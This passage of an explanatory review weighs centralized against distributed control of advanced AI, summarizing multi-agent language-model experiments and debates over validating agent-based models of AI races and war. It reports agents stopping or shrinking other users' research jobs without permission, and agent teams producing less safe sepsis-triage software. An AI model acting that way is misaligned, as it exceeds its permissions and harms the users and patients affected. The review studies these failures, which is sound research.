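| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 71 | 83 | 85 | 89 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did. In some environments, agents needed to message each other. Without messages, teams sharing the research budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

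Teams failed in different ways. As research teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent had the message in front of it only 47% to 67% of the time. In the clinic, when facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed a patient.

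The coordinator in the clinic experiment received every user's call, so it automatically had all the facts, which a real central authority may not. With GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the coordinator led by 36 percentage points when the facts about a patient came in over several calls, but by only 4 when they came in a single call. The experiment therefore doesn't test Hayek's objection that central authorities lack local knowledge.

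The outcome measure also favors some kinds of behavior. Agents running OpenAI's models or Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' research jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario because the score counts the total value of the completed work. Users whose jobs were stopped might judge the arrangement differently.

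Paliskara and colleagues closed or reversed most of the gaps without merging the agents. In the research teams, they added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, and these teams beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with 16. In the software release, they told everyone the manager's priorities and had a lead drop the last item. Both models' teams then reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they had the priorities but no lead. In the hardest release scenario, adding a lead without instructions lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%.

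In the clinic, they told agents to book urgent patients instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending a call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above the coordinator's 74.2%.

The most useful fix for the group orders was a software rule that blocked a purchase until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with this rule, 73% of Opus 5's and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded. When they reran the orders without changes, 46% and 30% succeeded, and allowing only a lead to make the purchase did no better than that.

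These results show that many agents need not coordinate poorly, but not that an improved team beats an equally improved coordinator. In the research scenarios, the lead's instructions were to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's were "Do your best for everyone". The software coordinator never received the manager's priorities. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same advice.

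### Separate agents that make the same choice

Giving each user an agent does not guarantee that the agents will decide independently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two servers. One had just recovered from a failure, but an outdated report still listed it as unavailable. At the last decision, nine agents each had one job left. The recovered server could complete six jobs and the other could complete two, so the group could finish eight of the nine.

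Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent a record of a successful job on the recovered server. Four of the five models then sent nearly all their jobs there, leaving the other server idle, and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and completed 4.9 on average. Agents that each independently chose the larger server with a probability of 74% would have completed an average of 7.4.

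The agents all had the same correct information and ran the same model. To test whether being so alike was the problem, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents in a group received different numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, and Gemini improved from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, Sol averaged 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Sol chose the larger server about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from differences among the agents in each group.

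Random numbers made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents how many others were competing did not reliably help either. The crowding was harmless when the larger server had room for every remaining job, or when agents had another chance to submit. How much harm identical behavior does therefore depends on the environment as well as the agents.

The nine-holder example in the previous section showed how a shared system can make separate holders fail together. Here, separate agents also lost the ability to divide up work. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could assign each job to a server, but did not test one.

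### Dividing one task among many agents

A single organization can divide a task among many agents that all serve the same owner. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on 12 consulting and software tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than a single agent but followed ethical rules less closely.

To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). All the agents ran the same Claude model and had the same goals. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

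The two goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the software discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Greater capability did not consistently make teams worse. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. On ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most other models had smaller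 ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete system less often, noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task and a smaller share in the news task.

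Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the single agent's level of safety, but requiring coders to report safety problems to the manager did not.

The teams already had a manager who assigned all the work, so in that sense both arrangements were centralized. The successful remedy also centralized responsibility for the final product and the power to fix it. The experiment is therefore more informative about how an AI project should organize its agents than about how many projects there should be. The lower safety scores also came with lower costs, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose to treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right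 one.

### Two players or three

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a simple game about war. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another player attacks. Peace is better for everyone than mutual attack. Players did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

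Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 with each of four models. War broke out in 65% of two-player games and 81.3% of three-player games. Part of this rise follows from the same arithmetic as the risk from several independent projects, because each added player is another potential attacker. If each player independently keeps the peace with probability *r*, then *r*² is 0.35, the share of two-player games without war, and *r* is about 0.59. Three players would all keep the peace with probability *r*³, or about 0.21, so war would occur in 79% of three-player games even if no player became more aggressive.

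That calculation treats the four models as if they behaved alike, which makes 79% an upper limit. Doing it separately for each model gives a lower figure:

| Model | War with two players | Expected with three if individual rates stay the same | Observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
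| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

A third potential attacker therefore accounts for about 6 of the 16 percentage points. The other 10 reflect a change in behavior, with 49% of players attacking in the two-player games and 62% in the three-player games. About three-quarters of the 10 points came from Claude Sonnet, which started no wars in 20 two-player games but had six in 20 three-player games. The effect of a third player on individual behavior thus depends heavily on a few games with one model.

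Other changes to the rules had larger effects than adding a third player. Letting two players exchange public messages reduced the rate of war to 42.5%. Telling them the game would last exactly ten periods raised it to 100%, because players expected betrayal at the end and attacked earlier to avoid it. Chupilkin did not test messages among three players, so the experiment cannot show whether communication would offset the added risk of war from a third player.

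The two-player and three-player games are both distributed arrangements. A centralized version would have only one player, with nobody to attack. The game also counts an attack by even one player as war. In terms of the nine-holder example, one reckless holder is enough to cause a disaster, which makes additional players look especially dangerous. It is also unclear whether language models behave enough like governments for any of this to apply to real wars.

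### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments use different versions of centralization and measure different outcomes.

| Experiment | More centralized version | More distributed version | Outcome | Version that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sharing groups | One leader over everyone at the start | Independent agents at the start | Exploitation of members | Distributed |
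| Shared pool of money | One agent with extra power | Four equal agents | Survival of the pool | Distributed |
| Budgets, clinics and group orders | One agent serving all users | One agent per user | Value, successes or requests honored | Centralized, before fixes |
| Software and consulting teams | One agent doing the whole task | A team with shared goals | Safety or ethics | Usually centralized |
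| War game | Two players | Three players | Whether anyone attacked | Two players |

The server experiment is missing from the table because Ezaki and colleagues did not include a centralized version.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different goals given to the central agent. Paliskara and colleagues told their coordinator to help everyone, so centralization solved coordination problems without creating a selfish ruler. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told their centers to maximize their own payoffs, so centralization gave one agent power over others whose interests it did not share. The two results are consistent, since a helpful center can outperform a team even if a selfish one would exploit its members.

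A decision about who controls advanced AI has to account for both possibilities. Suppose that a central authority turns out to be selfish with probability *s*. Let *c* be the benefit of a well-meaning center compared with a distributed arrangement, and let *h* be the harm done by a selfish one. Centralization is better on average if (1 − *s*)*c* is greater than *sh*, or equivalently if

*s* < *c*/(*c* + *h*)

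If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the chance of a selfish center has to be below 10%. The coordinator experiments provide some evidence about *c*, and the leader and king experiments provide some about *h*, but completed jobs and game payoffs have no common unit. None of the experiments can estimate *s*, because the researchers set each central agent's goals in its instructions.

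## How can anyone tell whether such a model is right?

Nobody can observe advanced AI under both centralized and distributed control, so modelers have to test the parts of a simulation they can compare with evidence. Economists and social scientists have worked this way for decades.

Tesfatsion distinguishes four kinds of validation in *Empirical Validation Issues for Agent-Based Computational Economics*. The examples in the last column apply them to a model of an AI race.

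| Kind of validation | What the modeler checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the starting conditions, parameter values and random events are realistic | The number of projects and the computing power each one has |
| Process | Whether the simulated interactions work as real ones do and obey constraints such as accounting rules | Whether developers test less when a rival pulls ahead |
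| Descriptive output | Whether the results match the data used to build the model | Past release dates |
| Predictive output | Whether the results match data that the modeler held back or collected later | Next year's release dates |

A model can pass some of these checks and fail others. The settings in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues do not come from data, so the model lacks input validation. The model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their own experiment has passed only a descriptive check.

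Economists also grade models by how closely their output matches reality. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes four levels. A Level 0 model is a caricature. At Level 1, a model's overall results look roughly like the real ones, and at Level 2, they match numerically. At Level 3, the behavior of the individual agents matches numerically too. Economics journals generally expect at least Level 1, though they sometimes accept a caricature meant only for exploration. Most of the AI models in the previous two sections are at Level 0, because their results were not compared with data from the AI industry.

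Many modelers call a model "validated" when they have only calibrated it. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, point out that this is circular, because a modeler who adjusts a model until it reproduces certain facts cannot use those facts as evidence for it. For example, Gan's 75% risk with three AI labs came from another group's scenario, so its agreement with that scenario is not evidence for either. Choi and Choi advise modelers to set aside some data before calibrating. In their illustrative table of six financial and economic studies, only one had undergone an out-of-sample test.

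Even a test on held-back data can mislead if the modeler tests many versions of a model. Suppose a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A modeler who tries 20 unrelated, worthless versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and may publish only that one.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose that AI companies spent 14% of their budgets on safety when there were three of them, and 8% when there were six. One modeler might assume that each additional competitor makes every company cut its safety spending by two percentage points. Another might assume that an investment boom drew in new companies and also made investors impatient with safety work. Both models would fit the data perfectly. But if the six companies merged into one, the first model would predict safety spending of 18%, while the second would predict that it stayed at 8% for as long as the boom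 lasted.

Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, call this problem under-determination and illustrate it with a model of economic growth that the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published in 1982. Firms in the model follow simple rules instead of finding the best possible plan. The model reproduced the historical paths of output, capital, labor and wages, but so can conventional growth models, which make very different assumptions about how firms behave. The match therefore can't show which account of firms is right.

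A model with many adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Suppose an industry has 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5 serious AI accidents in five successive years. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, so it can fit all five points exactly, but the same curve gives −17 accidents for the sixth year. Each uncertain rule or parameter in an agent-based model gives the modeler similar freedom. Windrum and colleagues warn that a model may have so many dimensions that it can produce any result, in which case reproducing the past explains very little.

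The most common way to limit this freedom is indirect calibration. The modeler chooses some known regularities, such as that unemployment tends to fall when job vacancies rise, then builds the agents from the best available evidence about how people and firms behave. The modeler runs the simulation with many combinations of parameters, discards those that fail to reproduce the regularities, and studies the rest. This often leaves several quite different versions of the model. If some versions rank a single AI project as safer and others rank several projects as safer, the data have not settled the question, and publishing only one version would hide that.

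Calibration can also lead modelers to focus on what is easy to measure. Windrum and colleagues give people's mental models as an example of something important that researchers can rarely observe. In a simulation of AI control, computing power and release dates would be fairly easy to calibrate, but a director's willingness to ignore a safety warning would not. A detailed, well-calibrated model could therefore still omit the factor that decides the result.

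Modelers can make the test harder by requiring a model to match many facts at once, or to match causes as well as patterns. Fagiolo and colleagues describe a method that estimates which economic variables affect which others in both real and simulated data. Its developers used it to compare a well-known agent-based model of the economy with US data from 1959 to 2014. The model matched the direction of 65% to 80% of the effects, depending on the statistical method. Random guessing would match about half if positive and negative effects were equally common. But the causal links in the real data are also estimates. One version of the method assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, which would rule out the investment boom in the example above without any evidence.

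History also happens only once. Windrum and colleagues discuss a model of the computer industry that reproduces the rise of IBM and the shift from mainframes to personal computers. A researcher using it for policy would want to know how the industry would have developed if IBM had stayed out of personal computers, but there is no record of that. It is also unclear whether the real history was a typical or an unlikely result of the forces at work.

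When disasters are rare, a safe track record is weak evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe under the present arrangement at 2% a year, and another puts it at 10%. Ten safe years would have a probability of 82% in the first model and 35% in the second, so they would favor the first by only 2.3 to 1. They would also provide no direct evidence about an arrangement that nobody had tried.

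Fagiolo and colleagues conclude that validation can never establish that a model describes the real process correctly. It can still expose bad models, which is useful when several models give conflicting results.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test their methods on artificial data, because they know the rules that produced it. Fagiolo and colleagues report such a test with simple random processes. Researchers treated each model in a group as "reality" in turn and checked whether four measures of fit would pick it out from the others. Three are common: the average squared gap between two series, the difference between their averages, and the difference between their variances. The fourth, which is newer, turns each series into a string of symbols and compares how often short patterns occur. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure identified the true model.

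| Group | Number of models | Patterns | Squared gap | Averages | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive moving-average models | 9 | 88 | 55 | 44 | 22 |
| Random walks with a steady drift | 12 | 92 | 67 | 58 | 17 |
| Random walks whose drift changes | 12 | 100 | 67 | 50 | 25 |
| Random walks whose volatility changes | 12 | 67 | 58 | 25 | 33 |

Choosing the model with the closest average gave the wrong answer at least half the time in three of the four groups. The pattern-based measure did much better, but it still failed to identify a third of the models in the last group. The conditions were also favorable, because the true model was always among the candidates, which someone modeling AI companies can't assume.

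The Ground Truth program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took this idea further by testing whether researchers could recover the known rules of simulated societies. Topcoder, a platform for programming competitions, hosted similar contests. Its *Phase 2 Power World Prediction Challenge* supported a group organized by the University of Chicago competing to understand several simulated environments. Contestants received data on individuals' demographics, policy votes and social ties, and had to build models to evaluate the effects of events such as an election. The *Phase 2 Conflict World Prediction Challenge* scored entries on held-back data and also included counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would happen under different conditions.

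The organizers of these tests can answer a counterfactual question about a simulated society by changing the conditions and running the program again. Nobody can do that with a real society, so the tests are a rare chance to check the kind of inference needed to compare centralized and distributed control of AI. For example, one team could secretly write a simulation of an AI race and release data only from runs with several developers. A second team would then have to predict from that data what would happen if the developers merged.

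If researchers in such a test couldn't recover the rules of an artificial society from plentiful data, they would have little reason to trust the same methods on a real one. Success would be less informative, because they would still need to show that real societies resemble the artificial one in the ways that matter.

### Does a good explanation have to predict?

Some modelers reject the idea that prediction is the main test of a model. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modeling, made the best-known case for this view in *Why Model?* (2008). He argues that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic will unfold is already using a model, but one with hidden assumptions that nobody can test. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see what happens. When critics ask whether a modeler can validate a model, Epstein recommends asking whether they can validate their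 own.

Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining events, deciding which data to collect, finding the most important uncertainties and narrowing outcomes to a plausible range. Scientists accept many explanations that don't yield precise forecasts. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes and electrostatics explains lightning, but scientists can't use either theory to predict exactly when and where the next one will strike.

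Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that these examples support the opposite conclusion. Plate tectonics does predict roughly where earthquakes will happen. It neither predicts nor explains the strength and date of a particular earthquake. In their view, an explanation is strong to the extent that it predicts, and a good model should lead scientists to new discoveries.

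Thompson and Derr use Schelling's housing model to show how even a very artificial model can produce a testable prediction. Mild preferences can produce segregation in that model, but people who insist on having mostly similar neighbors may keep moving without finding a place that satisfies them, which keeps the areas mixed. They infer that real integrated neighborhoods should contain many intolerant people who are trying to leave, while segregated ones should contain many tolerant people who are not unhappy enough to move. Researchers could check this with a survey. Thompson and Derr suspected that research would confirm it, but did not test it themselves.

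Klaus Troitzsch, another simulation researcher, thought that the two sides were using the word "prediction" differently. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, separates three questions that a prediction might answer:

1. What kinds of behavior can a system like this produce?
2. Which kind of behavior will this particular system show in the near future?
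3. What state will this particular system reach?

An answer to the third question can be an exact value or a range with a stated level of confidence. Troitzsch argues that a good explanation always answers the first question and may answer the second, but need not answer the third. For example, a correct model of a stock market could show how crashes happen, but forecasting a particular crash with it would require knowing every trader's beliefs and plans. Successful prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses accurately with a wrong model of the heavens.

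The AI race models mostly answer Troitzsch's first question, by showing how competition could make developers more or less careful. Epstein's argument is a good defense of this use, since the models reveal which assumptions deserve attention. But a government choosing between one project and several would need to know how likely a disaster actually is under each arrangement, or at least which arrangement makes it more likely. That is much closer to Troitzsch's third question, which a plausible explanation is not enough to answer.

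### The search for a prediction made in advance

By the definition of Bruce Edmonds, who studies social simulation, a model predicts if people can use it to anticipate well-defined aspects of unknown data, reliably and with a useful degree of accuracy. The prediction can be a number, a trend, or a claim that some event will not happen, as long as people can check it clearly afterward. How accurate it must be to be useful depends on the model's purpose. The data must be unknown to the modeler, so an out-of-sample test on old data is not enough. "Reliably" means that one lucky success is not enough and that users know when they can trust the model.

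Agent-based modelers have sometimes tried to arrange such tests. The European Social Simulation Association (ESSA, 2018) invited its members to predict that year's Swedish general election. The organizers suggested that modelers with more sophisticated representations of society could surely do better than opinion polls, whose reputation had recently suffered, but they had to cancel the competition.

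In *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019) publicly asked for documented examples of models that had predicted useful aspects of complex social systems. People could nominate any published work, including their own. In a follow-up, Edmonds reported that only one person had offered a possible example, and that it mostly explained data that were already known. Edmonds had also begun to survey the literature and had not yet found a convincing case. He noted that none of the many COVID-19 models available by then had a good track record yet, and that their developers kept adapting them to the latest data.

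The small response is weak evidence by itself, because busy researchers may have ignored the challenge and companies may keep successful models private. The unsuccessful literature search is stronger evidence, but it was still at an early stage and doesn't rule out successes in particular fields. Economists have since reported some promising forecasts.

Modelers still disagree about how to respond. Chattoe-Brown (2022), in *Is Agent-Based Modelling the Future of Prediction?*, argues that the method can contribute something distinctive to prediction in social science. Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, advises modelers not to imply that they can predict until independent tests have repeatedly confirmed it. One reason is that people who don't build models may take a casual claim too seriously. A minister who hears that a simulation "predicts" fewer disasters under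 a single AI project might not realize that the word refers only to the program's output.

### When new kinds of actors appear

A toy example shows that complexity alone does not make prediction impossible, though the complexity of social systems is a common explanation for this poor record. The example is a ring of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns one of two results to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

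Rule 110, one of 256 rules for updating a ring of cells, produces patterns so complex that a suitable arrangement of cells can carry out any computation. Yet someone who doesn't know which rule is in use can find it by testing all 256 against two successive snapshots of the ring. If the hidden rule is rule 110, seeing about 20 cells in the second snapshot is usually enough to eliminate the other 255. If one of the snapshots shows the whole ring, the observer can then calculate every later state exactly.

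Predicting a complex system can take a lot of computation. On a square grid where each cell responds to its eight neighbors, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Not knowing the order in which cells update can be just as much of a problem. If ten cells take turns in an unknown order at each step, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁵ possible sequences over ten steps. Both numbers are finite, and better data or a good theory could reduce them by ruling out most of the possibilities in advance.

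A new kind of cell creates a different problem. Suppose an observer has seen all eight combinations of "on" and "off", and then cells with a third state enter the ring. Three cells now have 27 possible combinations, and the observer has no data on 19 of them. Each of the 19 could have any of three results, so 3¹⁹ rules, more than a billion, fit the past data perfectly but make different predictions about the new cells. More data from before the new cells arrived would not eliminate any of these rules.

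Societies regularly produce new technologies, institutions and types of organization. A model built from past data may work for a while, but it becomes less useful as new actors and rules replace the old ones. Modelers can simulate future scenarios suggested by experts, although the results will depend on what the experts thought of. They can also watch for a growing gap between reality and the results of a model of the present, which may be a sign that the system is changing.

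Advanced AI is likely to be an especially severe case because it could add actors that have never existed before, such as companies run entirely by AI systems, or AI negotiators that draft and monitor treaties between states. If developers could reliably prove to each other that they had paused, the 2019 race model by Han and colleagues would need a fourth strategy, and there would be no record of how often anyone used it or what they gained.

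After AI has taken over most research, chips and electricity would probably still be limited, and governments would probably still worry about their rivals. But the important actors may be ones for which no data exist today. Simulations therefore have a much better chance of being right about near-term questions, such as how a merger of two AI companies would affect the pace of releases next year, than about who should control AI in that later period.

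Modelers also have much more evidence about distributed control than about centralized control. Several companies currently compete to build the most capable systems, so modelers can observe how developers behave when they have rivals. They have no comparable data on a single project that controls all frontier AI, and would have to rely on analogies such as the Manhattan Project. A model could therefore match today's industry closely and still be badly wrong about what would happen if the companies merged. Modelers could test predictions about competing companies against new data every year, but predictions about a single project would remain largely guesswork until someone built one.

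## Have agent-based models predicted conflict?

Agent-based models have reproduced known patterns of war and matched some maps of past violence. Researchers who publish conflict forecasts before the outcome is known mostly use other methods.

War is a useful test of agent-based models because states resemble independent AI developers in that each controls dangerous technology and no authority stands above them all. Political scientists have also long asked whether such a system stays balanced or ends with one power ruling the rest, a question close to whether distributed control of AI would last.

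### Balance or empire

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early model of conflict between states in 1977, with the states on a map of hexagons. According to Pepinsky's *From Agents to Outcomes* (2005), a state in their model attacks a neighbor with some probability and conquers it if it wins. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll used similar simulations in a 1990 book to examine realism, the theory that states pursue power and balance against stronger rivals.

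*The management of power in a warring state system* used a large simulation to compare three policies: balancing, collective security (in which states act jointly against an aggressor), and leaving others alone. Collective security, the idealist approach, did better than balancing, the realist one, at keeping individual states alive and at preserving a system of many states. Every simulation began with power spread among many states, so the study compares how states behave toward each other, not how many there are.

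Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, gives the rules of a later model in enough detail to follow. It starts with 900 states, each occupying one square of a 30-by-30 grid. Every period has five phases:

1. Each capital collects resources from its provinces. A province two squares away yields about 99% of its resources, one three squares away yields 60%, and a distant one yields about 20%.
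2. Each state divides its resources among its borders. It spreads 15% evenly and sends most of the rest to where its neighbors are strong or fighting is under way.
3. Each state decides whether to fight. It answers any attack, and it usually starts a war if it has more than about 2.2 times a neighbor's strength on their shared border.
4. The program decides whether either side has won. The stronger side needs a similar advantage, but chance plays a larger part.
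5. The winner takes territory. A state that loses a province carries on without it, while a state that loses its capital collapses.

In the run that Cederman describes in most detail, 66 states remained after 500 periods. Cederman then introduced a military innovation that lowered the threshold for attack by 10% and made attacks more likely to succeed. Each state had a 0.1% chance of adopting it in any period. By period 10,000, after a long series of wars, only six states remained.

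A 10% change matters so much because the probability of attack rises steeply around the threshold. With the paper's settings, a state with 2.1 times its neighbor's local strength has about a 9% chance of attacking in each period before the innovation and about a 95% chance after it.

Cederman also found that too high a threshold for attack in the first phase left fewer powers, which he attributes to weaker competition between states. Making attack harder therefore doesn't always preserve balance. He settled on a threshold of 2.2 because it produced about the right number of states. That many powers exist at the start of the second phase is thus partly a result of calibration, and isn't evidence that such a system is naturally stable.

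The distance rule also holds empires back, because a conqueror collects little from remote provinces but still has to defend them. Cederman's preliminary experiments suggested that this rule was very important in slowing conquest. The rule has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a developer can copy a model to a data center on another continent without losing 80% of its value. A modeler who borrowed Cederman's rules would therefore have to decide what, if anything, limits a leading developer's growth.

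In other models, different factors decide the outcome. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) use an analytical model of competing societies and find that one power tends to dominate when outsiders have little influence. Science 2.0 describes a simulation of state formation in which the two factors with the largest effect were how strongly a state's power affects its chance of winning and how long its leaders stay in office. The first factor resembles "decisiveness", which also changed the results when Emery and colleagues added it to the AI race.

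Such explanations could be tested against history. Europe never had a second Roman empire, while large empires repeatedly re-formed in China. Bennett's *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* describes building a computer model to investigate this contrast. A model that produced both outcomes from the same rules, using only measured differences in geography and neighbors, would pass a harder test than one adjusted separately for each region. It would still be explaining outcomes the modeler already knew.

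Pepinsky mainly objects that simulations of world politics take disputed theories for granted. The models he reviews generally treat states as the only actors, leaving out companies, ethnic groups and divisions within governments. They usually place states on a flat map with edges and let them fight only their neighbors. Cederman kept the neighbor rule in his 2003 model despite citing research that wars against an ally's enemy are more common than wars between neighbors. Pepinsky complains that modelers had not tested whether such choices change their results. He also points out that simulated data reflect the theory used to generate them, so they cannot confirm that theory.

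These criticisms apply more strongly to AI, because developers on different continents compete directly, and a group of employees or a government agency could matter as much as a whole company.

### The sizes of wars

Cederman mainly wanted to explain a pattern that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had found decades earlier. Richardson grouped deadly conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by size and counted 188 with about 1,000 deaths, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000, five with about 1 million, and two (the world wars) with about 10 million.

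Cederman checked the pattern on wars between states from 1820 to 1997. The probability that a war's death toll *S* exceeds some number *s* is roughly

P(*S* > *s*) = *C* × *s*ᴰ

where *C* is a constant and *D* is about −0.41. This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in *s* multiplies the probability by 10 to the power of −0.41, or about 0.39, whether the starting point is a thousand deaths or a million.

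The simulated wars followed a similar pattern, because one conquest could upset the balance elsewhere and set off others. But *D* depended on the size of the military innovation. An innovation that lowered the threshold by 5% gave −0.75, and one that lowered it by 15% gave −0.41, the same as the real figure. Cederman chose these sizes without data on real innovations, so the match at 15% is weak evidence for the model.

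Cederman acknowledges that the calibration was difficult, that wars in the model were too frequent to be realistic for Europe, and that the range of settings that produced a power law was "probably too narrow". The comparison also uses different measures, since the historical data count deaths while the simulation counts how many pairs of states were fighting and for how many periods. In the terms of the previous section, the model passed a descriptive check on a pattern known since 1948, but Cederman did not use it to forecast any war.

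The pattern still matters when comparing arrangements. Of the 21 wars Cederman lists from one simulated run, the largest two account for 70% of the fighting. An arrangement that halved the number of wars could easily make the world more violent if it also made the largest wars slightly more likely. A model of AI control that counts accidents or conflicts without measuring their severity would miss this kind of effect.

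### Do rival blocs cause wars?

Studies of real conflicts have found more war in periods when states belong to several rival blocs. But states may form blocs in response to danger, so this finding may not mean that having one bloc would reduce war. *Hierarchy and war* (van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of 200 states to show how danger could lead states to form blocs.

Two states are more likely to have a dispute if their interests differ. One then makes a demand without knowing exactly how costly the other would find a war. A larger demand would bring a better settlement, but the other state is more likely to refuse it and fight. States can also join a bloc led by one of three powers. The leader gives members better information about their opponents and raises the cost of war for outsiders who clash with them. In return, a member pays a tribute of

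(*T* − *z*) × *g*

where *T* is the base price, *z* is the member's strategic value to the leader, and *g* is the distance between their views on how states should be governed. A state joins whichever bloc leaves it best off, or stays independent.

Van Beek and colleagues ran each simulation for 50 rounds, changed one setting, ran it for another 50, and repeated this 200 times. When they made wars more costly or their costs less certain, more states joined blocs. Joining reduced the danger of war, but usually by less than the increase in danger that had made joining attractive. Periods with strong rival blocs could therefore have more wars, even though the blocs made war less likely.

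The model also explains why members of different blocs fight each other so often. States with opposing ideas about government tend to join different blocs, and they were more likely to fight even before joining. Blocs affect whether wars occur within or between them, without adding to the total number of wars.

The direction of causation matters for AI policy. If distrust between governments leads them to build separate AI systems, then a correlation between separate systems and tension does not show that merging the systems would bring peace, because the distrust might remain.

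However, the model's rules make it hard for blocs to cause wars. Van Beek and colleagues assume that leaders give members real protection, and they leave out coercion by leaders. Each war in the model is between two states, so an alliance cannot draw a whole bloc into a fight as alliances did in 1914. Of the 11 implications they list, eight match findings other scholars had already published and three are new conjectures. Explaining eight known findings with one set of rules is an achievement, but the three conjectures would test the model better.

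### Maps of violence

Some modelers have used detailed data on violence within countries. May Lim, Richard Metzler and Yaneer Bar-Yam published a well-known example in *Science* in 2007. As in Schelling's housing model, their agents move to be near their own group, so patches of each group form and grow. They proposed that violence is unlikely where groups are thoroughly mixed or where each has a large, clearly separate territory. They thought it more likely where a patch is big enough for its members to dominate public life but not big enough to keep the groups apart.

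Lim and colleagues searched census maps of the former Yugoslavia and India for patches of the critical size, then compared the results with places where violence had been reported. The two agreed closely, with a correlation of roughly 0.9 in Yugoslavia. They called this prediction, although the violence had already happened. Using a second country made a lucky fit somewhat less likely, but the test did not show whether the method could identify where or when violence would break out next.

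Nils Weidmann and Monica Duffy Toft disputed both the theory and the claimed accuracy in a 2010 comment. Any such theory has difficulty explaining when violence starts, because ethnic maps change slowly while violence can begin within weeks. Yugoslavia had much the same pattern of settlement in the peaceful 1980s as in 1991. A map of groups might help show where a war would be worst once political leaders had started it, but it leaves out their decision to start it.

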